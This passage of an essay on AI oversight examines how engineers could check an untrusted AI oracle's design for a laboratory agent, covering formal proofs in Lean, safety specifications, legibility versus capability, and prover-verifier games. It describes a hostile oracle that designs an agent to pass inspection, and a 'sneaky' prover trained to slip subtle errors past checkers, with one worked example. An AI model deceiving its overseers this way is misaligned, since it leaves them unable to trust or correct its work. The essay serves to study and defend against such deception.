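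Christiano's defender accepted the point about software, but pointed out that a correct claim to have found a security hole is usually easy to check. To make the difference clearer, let bad(*d*, *s*) be 1 if design *d* does something unacceptable in situation *s*, and 0 otherwise.

- *d* is flawed if bad(*d*, *s*) = 1 for at least one *s*.
- *d* is sound if bad(*d*, *s*) = 0 for every *s*.

A critic can show that a design is flawed by finding one situation in which the agent fails, and engineers can confirm the failure by simulating it. Showing by testing that the design is sound would require trying every situation. Suppose the agent's behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a freezer is working or an invoice is overdue. That makes about 1.1 trillion situations, which would take a computer 13 days to test at a million per second. With 60 such facts, it would take more than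 36,000 years.

The holder could therefore get help from another AI that looks for flaws, as long as the two systems aren't cooperating against the engineers. But as another participant in the discussion objected, fixing reported flaws one by one never gives you reason to believe that none are left.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) illustrates the disagreement with goods in Wentworth's own house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator and carpet. He says that if he researched one of them in depth, he would usually find a fault that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He doesn't notice these faults when he buys, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which he has argued about with Christiano. It blows indoor air out through the hose, and warm air then leaks into the house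 to replace it. The owner feels a cold breeze and may never learn about the leak. Wentworth expects similar unnoticed faults in alignment work that people delegate to AI, because they don't fully understand what they want or what to pay attention to.

Some readers had a different experience of household goods. One wrote that research into a popular product mostly turns up clever ideas he would never have thought of. A buyer can find a decent refrigerator in an hour, and it hardly matters that a month of research could have found a slightly better one. This seems right about refrigerators, where a hidden fault costs a little money, but it is less reassuring about an agent that might have been designed to pass the buyer's inspection.

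Christiano and Wentworth are partly arguing about different claims. Christiano claims that checking something takes less work than making it, while Wentworth often attacks the stronger claim that checking is easy. Both could be right. The comparison matters most to a company choosing between doing a job itself and paying a contractor. It helps the holder much less, because the engineers could not have made the design at all. Checking it might be a thousand times easier than inventing it and still be too hard for six people in three months.

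### What people evaluate well

*Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it, rather than giving a general rule. "Number go up" domains have a clear score, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Normal science is vaguer because people have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but new experiments and mathematics can expose mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record in normal science and a fairly weak one in conceptual research, where disagreements last for a very long time.

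Questions about the laboratory agent fall into all three groups. The engineers can measure how many experiments it completes per month. They can simulate a supplier's bankruptcy to test whether the agent orders sensibly when that happens. But at the time of the audit, it is mostly a conceptual question whether the agent would still serve the director's aims in five years, with new staff and much better instruments.

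Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate AI-written alignment research when experiments or formal methods can test it. But he is discussing systems about as good as the best human experts, and he initially sets aside the possibility that they are scheming against their users. He also notes that people usually judge work partly by what they know about how it was produced, for instance that a colleague was honestly trying to get it right. The engineers know very little about how the oracle produced its design, so they have to judge it almost entirely on its content.

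Even ordinary software, which people can test fairly well, is hard to judge by its results alone. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of code changes doubles while the share later reverted does not rise. Christiano could reasonably count this in his favour, because the firm would have added much more AI-written code with no obvious drop in quality.

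This result should be less reassuring to the holder. If the firm makes twice as many changes and reverts the same share, it reverts about twice as many. More importantly, a firm reverts a change when somebody notices that it caused trouble, so the measure would miss a change that worked well but quietly did something nobody wanted, like the single-hose air conditioner. The firm's AI tools also presumably wouldn't try to hide their mistakes, whereas the oracle might.

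### What a proof checker certifies

If reading and testing can't cover every situation, a mathematical proof might. People have proved that there are infinitely many primes without listing them, and similarly one can prove that a program never exceeds a spending limit without trying every input. But readers can overlook a mistake in a long proof. A formal proof removes most of that problem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps.

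Lean, which Hales describes as the most popular such system among mathematicians, is both a programming language and a proof checker. The user writes a statement in Lean's language and then a proof of it. A small program called the kernel goes through the proof and accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. For the laboratory, the statement might be:

For every sequence of events *e* and every month *t*, spending(*agent*, *e*, *t*) ≤ $20,000

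If the kernel accepts a proof of this, the proof is as good from a hostile oracle as from a trusted colleague, because the kernel checks only the steps. This isn't true of anything else the oracle could attach to a design.

The proof can also be far too long to read. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that AI had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Hales, this took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. At 200 lines an hour, the six engineers would need more than five years to read that much. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years.

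Machine checking can also find mistakes that many expert readers have missed. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (2026), by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, covers a theorem whose original proof, by about a hundred mathematicians, fills thousands of journal pages. While producing the formal version, which has 43.1 million lines, the team found a problem in a published argument and had to work around it.

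The method works on programs too. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported in his talk *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. Compression is a particularly favourable case because everybody agrees on the main requirement, which is that compressing a file and then decompressing it should give back the original.

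The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes one that let the kernel accept an invalid proof. The developers fixed it within an hour of the report. An oracle might well find others, so the engineers should run several independent checkers. This risk seems fairly manageable, since a kernel is small and many people have an interest in getting it right.

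### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. This was a large test of checking without understanding. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript.

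The mathematics blog Xena reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A wrong sign is the sort of mistake that Lean's kernel catches, so the episode supports the case for machine checking. It also shows how easily an error in one result spreads to others that rely on it, as a flaw in a shared piece of code would in an agent's design.

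Lean code alone doesn't show that a paper's main result has been checked. Xena looks at 290 of the theorems that have code and finds that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and some of the code proves an intermediate result instead. One manuscript settles an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have believed that the kernel had checked the whole result.

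*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a less visible mismatch. It distinguishes between an AI finding any proof of a theorem that Lean accepts and an AI translating a written proof faithfully, step by step. The first job is easier, but success at it doesn't show that the written proof is right. The paper examines OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

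This doesn't affect the theorem, because the kernel accepted a proof of it. But a person who wants to know why the theorem is true will read the written version, which the kernel did not check. The engineers could end up in the same position with an agent, with a certified proof that nobody can read and a written explanation that describes a different argument.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, he writes that he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Relying on authority is a serious loss for a mathematician who wants to understand the subject. It should bother the holder less, because the authority here is a small program that many people have examined,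 and a much better authority than the oracle.

Some institutions require more than a correct result. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each 2027 submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. The committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video is evidence of the author's understanding, but it does little to show that the theorem is true. The holder could similarly refuse any design that none of the six engineers can explain to the other five. This would expose parts that all six had approved without understanding. It would not expose a flaw that the explaining engineer had missed, since he or she would explain the bad design clearly and sincerely.

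### Somebody still has to read the statement

Once a proof has been checked, the engineers don't have to read it, but they do have to read the statement it proves. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

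That slip would do little damage. The statement is false, so nobody could prove it, and the failure would lead people to the mistake. A slip in the other direction is more dangerous, because a statement weaker than its author intended may be true and easy to prove. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) tests this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about writing even numbers as sums of two primes. One small change made the statement trivially true, so six kernels correctly accepted the proof.

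Reading a statement can take a lot of work if it depends on many definitions. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, in Lean took more than 10,000 lines of new code. For the classification of finite simple groups, Xena counts around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, out of 43.1 million lines in the whole formalisation. One person could read those definitions in about a week at the pace of a careful code review, but Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

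According to Xena, by far the best evidence that the classification theorem is stated correctly is that the AI proved it. This makes sense because the theorem lists every finite simple group. An error in defining one would probably leave a real group off the list, and the statement would then be false and have no proof.

The engineers can't rely on that reasoning, because mistakes in safety statements tend to make them easier to prove. Suppose they want a proof that the agent never orders from an unlisted supplier, but their definition of "order" leaves out automatic renewals of existing subscriptions. The proof then doesn't have to cover renewals, and the kernel accepts it even though the agent can keep paying for a subscription with a company that the laboratory has removed from its list. A successful proof is therefore almost no evidence that this definition is right, though it would be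 some evidence for a definition in mathematics.

People who verify software for a living have noticed the same shift. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that AI working with formal methods is very good at finding real bugs. But they say that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes the specification and the choice of what to model and assume. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the matter.

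### Proofs about an agent in the world

The most ambitious plan for using proofs in this way is "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a powerful AI system should come with three things. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the model. Write *M* for the set of worlds that the model allows, *A* for the agent, and *S*(*A*, *w*) for the claim that the agent behaves acceptably in the world *w*. The verifier has to establish:

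For every *w* in *M*, *S*(*A*, *w*)

The guarantee may also be a probability, for example that the chance of a serious accident stays below one in a million.

This is close to what the holder would like. The oracle could do the hard work of finding the proof, and the engineers could trust the result without trusting the oracle. But the formula can be true and the laboratory can still come to harm, because the real world may not be among the worlds in *M*. This is the problem in item 29 of Yudkowsky's list, and the air conditioner is an example. A thirteenth-century model of the world would have included nothing about ammonia, yet a proof that the machine was safe according to that model would have been valid. The engineers can partly guard against this by making *M* very broad, so that the proof has to hold even if suppliers lie or instruments fail in odd ways. But if they make it too broad,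 no useful agent will satisfy the formula, because in some of those worlds every action does harm.

*S* may be harder still. Some parts are easy to write, such as the spending limit or a rule that the agent must stop within a second when somebody presses a button. But the holder also wants an agent that stays aligned with the laboratory's aims, and nobody has a precise statement of what that means. The engineers might try "the agent does only what the director approves of", but an agent could satisfy this by misleading her. They might change it to "what the director would approve of if fully informed", but then they would have to define mathematically what it means to be fully informed, and what a particular person would think in a state she'll never reach. They would also have to decide what happens when the director changes her mind or retires.

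A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post applies the same point to choosing a refrigerator. Suppose an AI gives you a proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for you according to your long-term values. You could check every step of the logic and still not know whether the proof makes the right assumptions about your values, because you don't know them well enough. The commenter adds that even for ordinary software, writing down exactly what you want in a formal language often takes as much work as writing the program.

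The engineers can probably get proofs about the limits around the agent, such as what it can spend, whom it can pay and which machines it can start. These proofs would be valuable, and they would hold even if an unreadable neural network made every decision within the limits, as long as ordinary code enforced those limits. Proving that the network chooses experiments well would require a specification of a good choice, and if anyone could write one precisely, the laboratory would need the network much less.

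The engineers should write the specification themselves, before they see any design, because the oracle could write one that a bad agent would satisfy. They can also test the specification by building a few agents they know are bad, including one that buys through forgotten subscriptions and one that skips contamination checks on Fridays, and checking that each one violates it. That would catch many gaps like the missing subscriptions, but only for the kinds of bad agent the engineers think of building.

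## Must a legible design be a weaker one?

The engineers can refuse any design they can't check, but the agent they refuse might have run the laboratory better than the one they accept. There are several theoretical arguments that requiring legibility must reduce capability. These arguments are separate from researchers' measurements of capability loss in particular systems, and some are much stronger than others.

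### Choosing from fewer designs

Let *D* be the set of designs the oracle could supply, *L* the legible ones among them, and *q*(*d*) the quality of design *d*. Every design in *L* is also in *D*, so:

max of *q*(*d*) over *L* ≤ max of *q*(*d*) over *D*

A restriction can therefore never improve the best available option. It costs nothing only if one of the best designs happens to be legible.

An invented example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose the oracle considers a million designs whose quality follows a normal distribution. On average, the best of them is 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. If one design in ten is legible, and legibility is unrelated to quality, the best of the 100,000 legible designs is on average 4.38 standard deviations above the mean. If only one in a thousand is legible, that figure falls to 3.24.

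Suppose the laboratory's average design completes 100 useful experiments a month, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of a million designs would complete about 149. The best legible one would complete about 144 if a tenth of the designs were legible, and 132 if a thousandth were. Even in the second case, the holder would reject 99.9% of the designs and lose only about 11% of the output. A wider search would also help. If a tenth of ten million designs were legible, there would be a million legible designs to choose from, and the best would again be 4.86 standard deviations above average, at about 149 experiments a month.

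The example is only illustrative, since nobody knows how the quality of agent designs varies or how many of them six engineers could check. The result also depends on whether legible designs tend to be better or worse than the others. If they average one standard deviation worse, the best of 100,000 of them falls from 4.38 to 3.38. If they average one standard deviation better, it rises to 5.38, and the best design overall is very probably legible, so the restriction sacrifices almost no quality.

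The loss also depends on how widely the designs vary in quality. Legible designs might have the same average but vary half as much, perhaps because requiring readability excludes both the worst designs and the strangest brilliant ones. The best legible design would then reach only 2.19. The loss is also larger if a few designs are far better than the rest. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for example, keeping one design in ten cuts the quality of the best by about two thirds.

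The inequality also concerns true quality, which the holder can't see. If some designs only look good, the one that looks best of the million may be worse than the best legible one. The holder could then get a better agent by choosing only from the legible designs.

### Arguments too long for people to follow

Work on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, suggests that good legible designs could be very rare. Researchers in this area count the steps in an argument that a judge would have to check. An AI may be able to judge a large step at once, while a person needs it broken into smaller ones.

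The extended Church–Turing thesis, a common but unproven assumption in computer science, limits the difference. Under this thesis, a simple standard computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, so *n* steps become at most about *n*ᵏ for some fixed *k*. A person with a pencil and enough paper could follow that computer one step at a time, so in principle people can check anything an AI works out.

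In practice *n*ᵏ can be far too large to check. If an engineer checks one step a minute, the team can check 180,000 steps in its 3,000 hours. If an argument takes the AI 1,000 steps and *k* is 2, the human version has a million steps, more than five times what the team can check. If *k* is 3, it has a billion steps, which would take more than 8,000 person-years to check. The debate researchers mention the possibility that *k* is 100, in which case the number of steps would have 301 digits.

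The way AI systems learn makes a large gap plausible. The oracle might predict a supplier's bankruptcy because the supplier's invoices resemble those of failed companies in the oracle's training data. It could recognise the resemblance in a moment, but a person might have to compare the invoices with the records of millions of companies. Nobody would finish that many comparisons, even though no single one would be hard.

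None of this shows how large the gap is for a laboratory agent. The gap also matters only where people can't check the result directly. A sudoku solution, for example, is equally easy to check however long the solver took. People can also learn to take larger steps. A chess grandmaster who has learned a concept from AlphaZero can presumably judge at a glance a position that once needed a long analysis. With debate, the engineers might need to check only a few steps of a long argument, though obfuscated arguments, in which even the AI systems can't find the mistake, limit this approach.

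### Explanations simpler than the agent

Perhaps the engineers could make do with a shorter explanation that leaves things out. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves what he calls the Complexity Gap Theorem about such explanations. Treat the agent as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and the explanation as another function *g* from the same inputs to the same kind of outputs. Let *K*(*f*) be the length of the shortest program that computes *f*, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. For some constant *c*:

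If *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

The proof is by contradiction. If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for *f*, which is impossible.

The theorem is true, but it follows almost directly from the definitions and shows less than it might seem to. Under those definitions, an explanation must be an attempt to reproduce the agent's outputs. "The agent never pays an unlisted supplier" therefore doesn't qualify, though the engineers may care about it more than about anything else. The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input, which could be an order for paper clips or an order that bankrupts the laboratory.

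Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. For example, the 300-line training program turned ten years of laboratory records into an unreadable network. If the engineers fix the random numbers it uses, the program and the records together determine every weight, so *K*(*f*) can't be much larger than their combined length. But a person who had read both would still not know what the network had learned.

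Rao also points out that an explanation of an agent's behaviour near one input can be far simpler than an explanation of all its behaviour. For example, if a delivery estimate never changes by more than a day when an order grows or shrinks by up to 10%, a single number gives the estimate for every order in that range to within a day.

The larger difficulty with using the theorem against the holder is that it compares an agent with a simpler substitute, and an agent that is already legible needs no substitute. To conclude that legible agents are weaker, one must also assume that good agents have to be complicated.

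Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to connect the two. Let *Q*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that an AI gives answer *y* to request *x*. Let *e* be a complete description of those probabilities for that request, and let *C*(*y*|*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. Leaving out some small terms, and averaging over requests and their correct answers:

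average of −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + average length of *e* ≥ average of *C*(*y*|*x*)

The first term is small if the AI gives correct answers a high probability. With the description *e*, you can encode an answer in about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits, so an answer with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten bits. The inequality holds because the description and the code together form a program that produces *y* from *x*, and they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. If the correct answers are complicated, the AI must therefore either perform poorly or need a long description.

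This trade-off is real, but it is weak for short decisions. A program that prints *y* is about as long as *y*, so the right-hand side is never much larger than the length of the answer. If the agent's answer is a 200-character purchase order, the inequality can't require a description longer than about 200 characters, which the engineers could read in seconds. The real description may be vastly longer, but the inequality doesn't show that it has to be. The trade-off is stronger for an AI that produces images with millions of pixels.

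Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that a short program that performed well would avoid the problem. They doubt that one exists for producing text, because no program did it well before large language models. For most applications, they recommend abandoning completely faithful explanations and explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use.

### Behaviour that nobody can predict

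The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to run every step. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he argues that no set of rules can guarantee that an irreducible AI will never do anything bad. He says the only sure way to avoid surprises is to exclude irreducible behaviour, but an AI restricted in this way "can't make use of the full power of computation".

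Wolfram's later essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* illustrates this with an experiment on a grid of black and white cells. Each cell takes its colour from three cells in the row above, according to one of two simple rules. The aim is to choose a rule for each cell so that a pattern starting from one black cell dies out after exactly 50 rows. A computer changes the rule for one cell at random, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats. This process easily finds arrangements that work, but most have no recognisable mechanism. Wolfram concludes that machine learning likewise finds complicated behaviour that happens to work. He thinks it unlikely that machine learning could have succeeded as it has if people had required it to be understandable.

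The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt that a legible design must be weaker. Wolfram shows that a person can solve the problem by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place. Random changes usually miss this solution. The tangles therefore come at least partly from the search method, and an oracle that looked for simple solutions might find some that training misses. An experiment on a toy grid can't show how often simple solutions exist for harder tasks.

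Useful work may also not require much of this power. In the 2023 essay, Wolfram judged that ChatGPT presumably does almost only "quite shallow" computation, and that brains seem to specialise in it too. If so, an agent could do a great deal of what people do without much irreducible behaviour.

Even an irreducible agent could be legible. Wolfram showed that programs a person can read in a minute may behave in ways nobody can predict. A programmer could read all 14,000 lines of the old Stockfish and still have to run it to find out which move it would play. Irreducibility prevents the engineers from foreseeing everything the agent will do, but they could still read its code and be sure of particular things about it. Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of predictable behaviour, such as a cell on the left edge that always stays black.

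### The argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a stronger claim, with an argument in four steps:

1. Suppose that a set of rules which people can read completely described what a large language model does.
2. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program that researchers built in the 1980s from if-then rules they had collected by interviewing experts.
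3. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules exists, and the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that readable rules can't capture.

The argument is weakest between steps 2 and 3, where "expert system" changes meaning. The expert systems of the 1980s were weaker, but they contained only the rules that people could write by hand. Step 2 covers every possible set of readable rules, including sets that only an oracle could find, and nobody has shown that all of these are weaker.

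The conclusion also goes further than the argument supports. Even if readable rules could not capture everything a language model does, they might still capture many valuable parts of it. The short rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres is one example.

Cheng considers whether a larger AI could explain a smaller one, but objects that someone would then have to explain the larger AI, and so on forever. This would be a serious problem if the engineers had to trust the oracle's explanation. But the regress stops wherever they can check the explanation themselves, just as they can accept a formal proof without understanding the AI that found it.

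Cheng's best evidence is that people spent decades trying to write down what experts know, and language models overtook them by learning from examples. Cheng compares this knowledge to the skill of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the depth of the blade, and each of these affects the others. Cheng argues that nobody could ever turn such a skill into rules. The history suggests that people can't, but it is weaker evidence about an oracle that could test billions of rules against examples.

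### When many models are equally good

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) starts from an observation much like the Complexity Gap Theorem but reaches a conclusion far better for the holder. She argues that a separate explanation of an unreadable model must be wrong somewhere, because if it were perfect, nobody would need the original. She concludes that people making important decisions should use a readable model in the first place, and calls it a "myth" that this necessarily makes predictions less accurate.

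The main reason is that many models often predict about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Let *F* be all the models under consideration, *L*(*f*) the error of model *f* on the data, and *f*\* the model with the smallest error. For a small tolerance *θ*, the Rashomon set is:

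{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *θ* }

If a large and varied set of models are all nearly as good as the best one, at least one of them is probably simple. Semenova and colleagues consider a case where the simple models are a random sample of all the models. Suppose there are 100,000 models and 1% of them are nearly as good as the best. If 526 models are simple, there is at least a 99% chance that one or more of those is nearly as good as the best. They say that the random sample is artificial. Real simple models are similar to each other and might all miss the same pattern.

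In the example with a million designs, quality follows a normal distribution, so near-best designs are scarce. Only six or seven lie within half a standard deviation of the typical best. In Rudin's picture, by contrast, quality has a ceiling and a great many models fall just below it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) attributes the ceiling to noise. If an outcome depends partly on chance, no model can predict that part, so a more complex model has little left to gain.

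American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release, and it requires more than 130 facts about that person. According to Rudin, three if-then rules that use only age and the number of past crimes are equally accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an unreadable model and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well on the data, and one won a prize.

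Simple models can be very hard to find. Trying every list of rules for even a fairly small dataset might take a laptop until the end of the universe. The program that found the three rules took less than a minute, because its designers proved theorems that let it skip most of the lists. An oracle should be very good at this sort of search, so it might find readable designs that people have missed.

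Reading a model can also lead to a better one. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came after people read the models, noticed mistakes in the data and corrected them. This is consistent with the inequality at the start, which compares options in a fixed set, because reading the models added better options to the set.

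Rudin's argument is much weaker where there is little noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can improve accuracy more, and Rudin agrees that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. Even in vision, some legibility may be possible with little loss of accuracy. One network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training examples, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary network it is based on. But people can't understand how it measures the similarity between two parts.

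In the laboratory agent, delivery times and prices are noisy, so simple rules might predict them nearly as well as any network. Reading microscope images probably needs a network. Choosing experiments falls in between, because results depend partly on luck but a good choice depends on understanding the scientific literature. Rudin's evidence also comes almost entirely from single predictions, whereas an agent makes long series of decisions that affect one another.

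The holder can roughly tell which case applies before asking for a legible design. Semenova and colleagues found that when very different methods perform about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set tends to be large. If several unrelated designs run a simulated laboratory equally well, a simple one is probably worth looking for.

### Checking a few properties

The engineers may not need to predict or explain every output, because ordinary code can enforce limits on an agent that nobody can read, as with the monthly spending limit. More generally, let safe(*x*, *a*) be 1 if action *a* is acceptable in situation *x*, and 0 otherwise. A guard between the agent and the world then works like this:

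guarded(*x*) = agent(*x*) if safe(*x*, agent(*x*)) = 1, and otherwise "do nothing and call the director"

If doing nothing is always acceptable, the guarded agent acts acceptably in every situation. The guard is one of Wolfram's predictable pockets, built on purpose. The Complexity Gap Theorem doesn't rule this out, because nobody is trying to reproduce the agent's outputs.

A guard reduces capability only when it blocks something worth doing. If it stopped 2% of orders and half of those were sensible, the laboratory would lose 1% of its orders and some of the director's time. The engineers could read the list of blocked orders to estimate this loss and loosen any rule that was too strict.

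But most of the job is judging which experiments are worth the money, and a guard can't do that. For that part, the holder may still have to choose between a readable rule that performs worse and a network that nobody can read. Doing nothing isn't always acceptable either. If a freezer fails at night and the guard blocks the repair because the only available firm isn't on the list, the samples will thaw by morning.

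## How much capability has legibility cost where it has been measured?

The theoretical arguments do not show how large the loss is. The flower recogniser assembled from readable parts scored 76%, compared with 92% for an ordinary network. Other researchers have measured the loss in school mathematics, in small language models and in one model with eight billion parameters. Their results range from almost no loss to a thousandfold increase in computation, mostly because they tried to make very different things readable.

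### School mathematics for a weak checker

The best-known figure comes from Kirchner and colleagues, whose definition of legibility fits the holder's case. They used language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute scored how convincing each one was.

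Training goes in rounds. The researchers first train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier provers. Then they train the prover, whose instructions give it either a helpful role or a sneaky one. In the sneaky role it has to slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Let *V* be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The prover's reward is:

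- *V*, if *V* is above zero and the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −*V*, if *V* is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if *V* is zero or below

A helpful prover therefore gets the most reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so methods that fooled it before tend to stop working.

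For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover that was rewarded only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. The prover no longer had any incentive to write clearly, though it was never rewarded for confusing people.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy in that experiment at 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the one trained on correctness alone. OpenAI's short summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), says the checkable prover achieved half the improvement of the one trained on correctness alone. Together, these figures would put the starting model's accuracy at around 40%.

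Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall a "legibility tax", the performance a system loses when it must also produce work that a weaker checker can verify. They credit the idea to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a 2022 essay by their co-author Jan Leike. An alignment tax is the extra burden of making an AI system safe.

A 20-point drop in accuracy is large, since it doubles the share of wrong answers from 20% to 40%. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their method overstates the loss. The prover reasoned and explained its answer in the same text, so requiring clear explanations also restricted its reasoning. They suggest letting one model reason without that restriction and training a second to turn the result into something people can check.

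### What the human judges could tell

In the main test with people, 75 judges gave 15,983 verdicts on whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds for each solution and never learned whether they had been right. They could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions.

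Checkability training largely prevented this. Over the rounds, the judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as the starting model's, although the prover had become much better at mathematics. Nobody had trained the prover on human verdicts, so legibility to a small model seems to carry over to people, at least in this experiment. This is encouraging for the holder, because a small model can check millions of drafts, far more than six engineers could.

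It is less obvious that the legible prover is the better one to use. Suppose that judges err on 20% of its solutions and 40% of the other prover's (the rates are invented, but the twofold ratio is not), and that a user keeps only the solutions the judges accept. Out of 100 solutions, the legible prover gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and the judges accept 48 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The other prover gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and the judges again accept 48 and 8, so the user does equally well with either prover. If the judges err on 10% and 20% instead, the user gets 4 wrong solutions from each prover, but 54 right ones from the legible prover and 64 from the other.

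So legibility may help a user very little when the prover is honest and usually right. It helps much more when the user can't rely on the prover's record, as the holder can't. If all 100 solutions were flawed, the judges in the first example would accept 20 of the legible ones and 40 of the others.

That calculation assumes that people catch deliberate flaws as often as accidental ones, and the evidence for this is thin. The main test included no solutions from the sneaky prover. Those appeared only in an earlier pilot, which had ten judges and a one-minute limit. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. The judges caught a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions, but the share fell from round to round. They worked through the rounds in order over a month, so practice may have hidden part of the decline, or fatigue may have exaggerated it.

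The sneaky prover's work did become subtler. In one late example, two flatmates are painting rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution sets out every step in order but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore has the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, so each pays $100 instead of $75. Redoing the division would reveal the error, but someone with only 45 seconds to check the solution might well not do that.

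The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to attack it. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable for several rounds.

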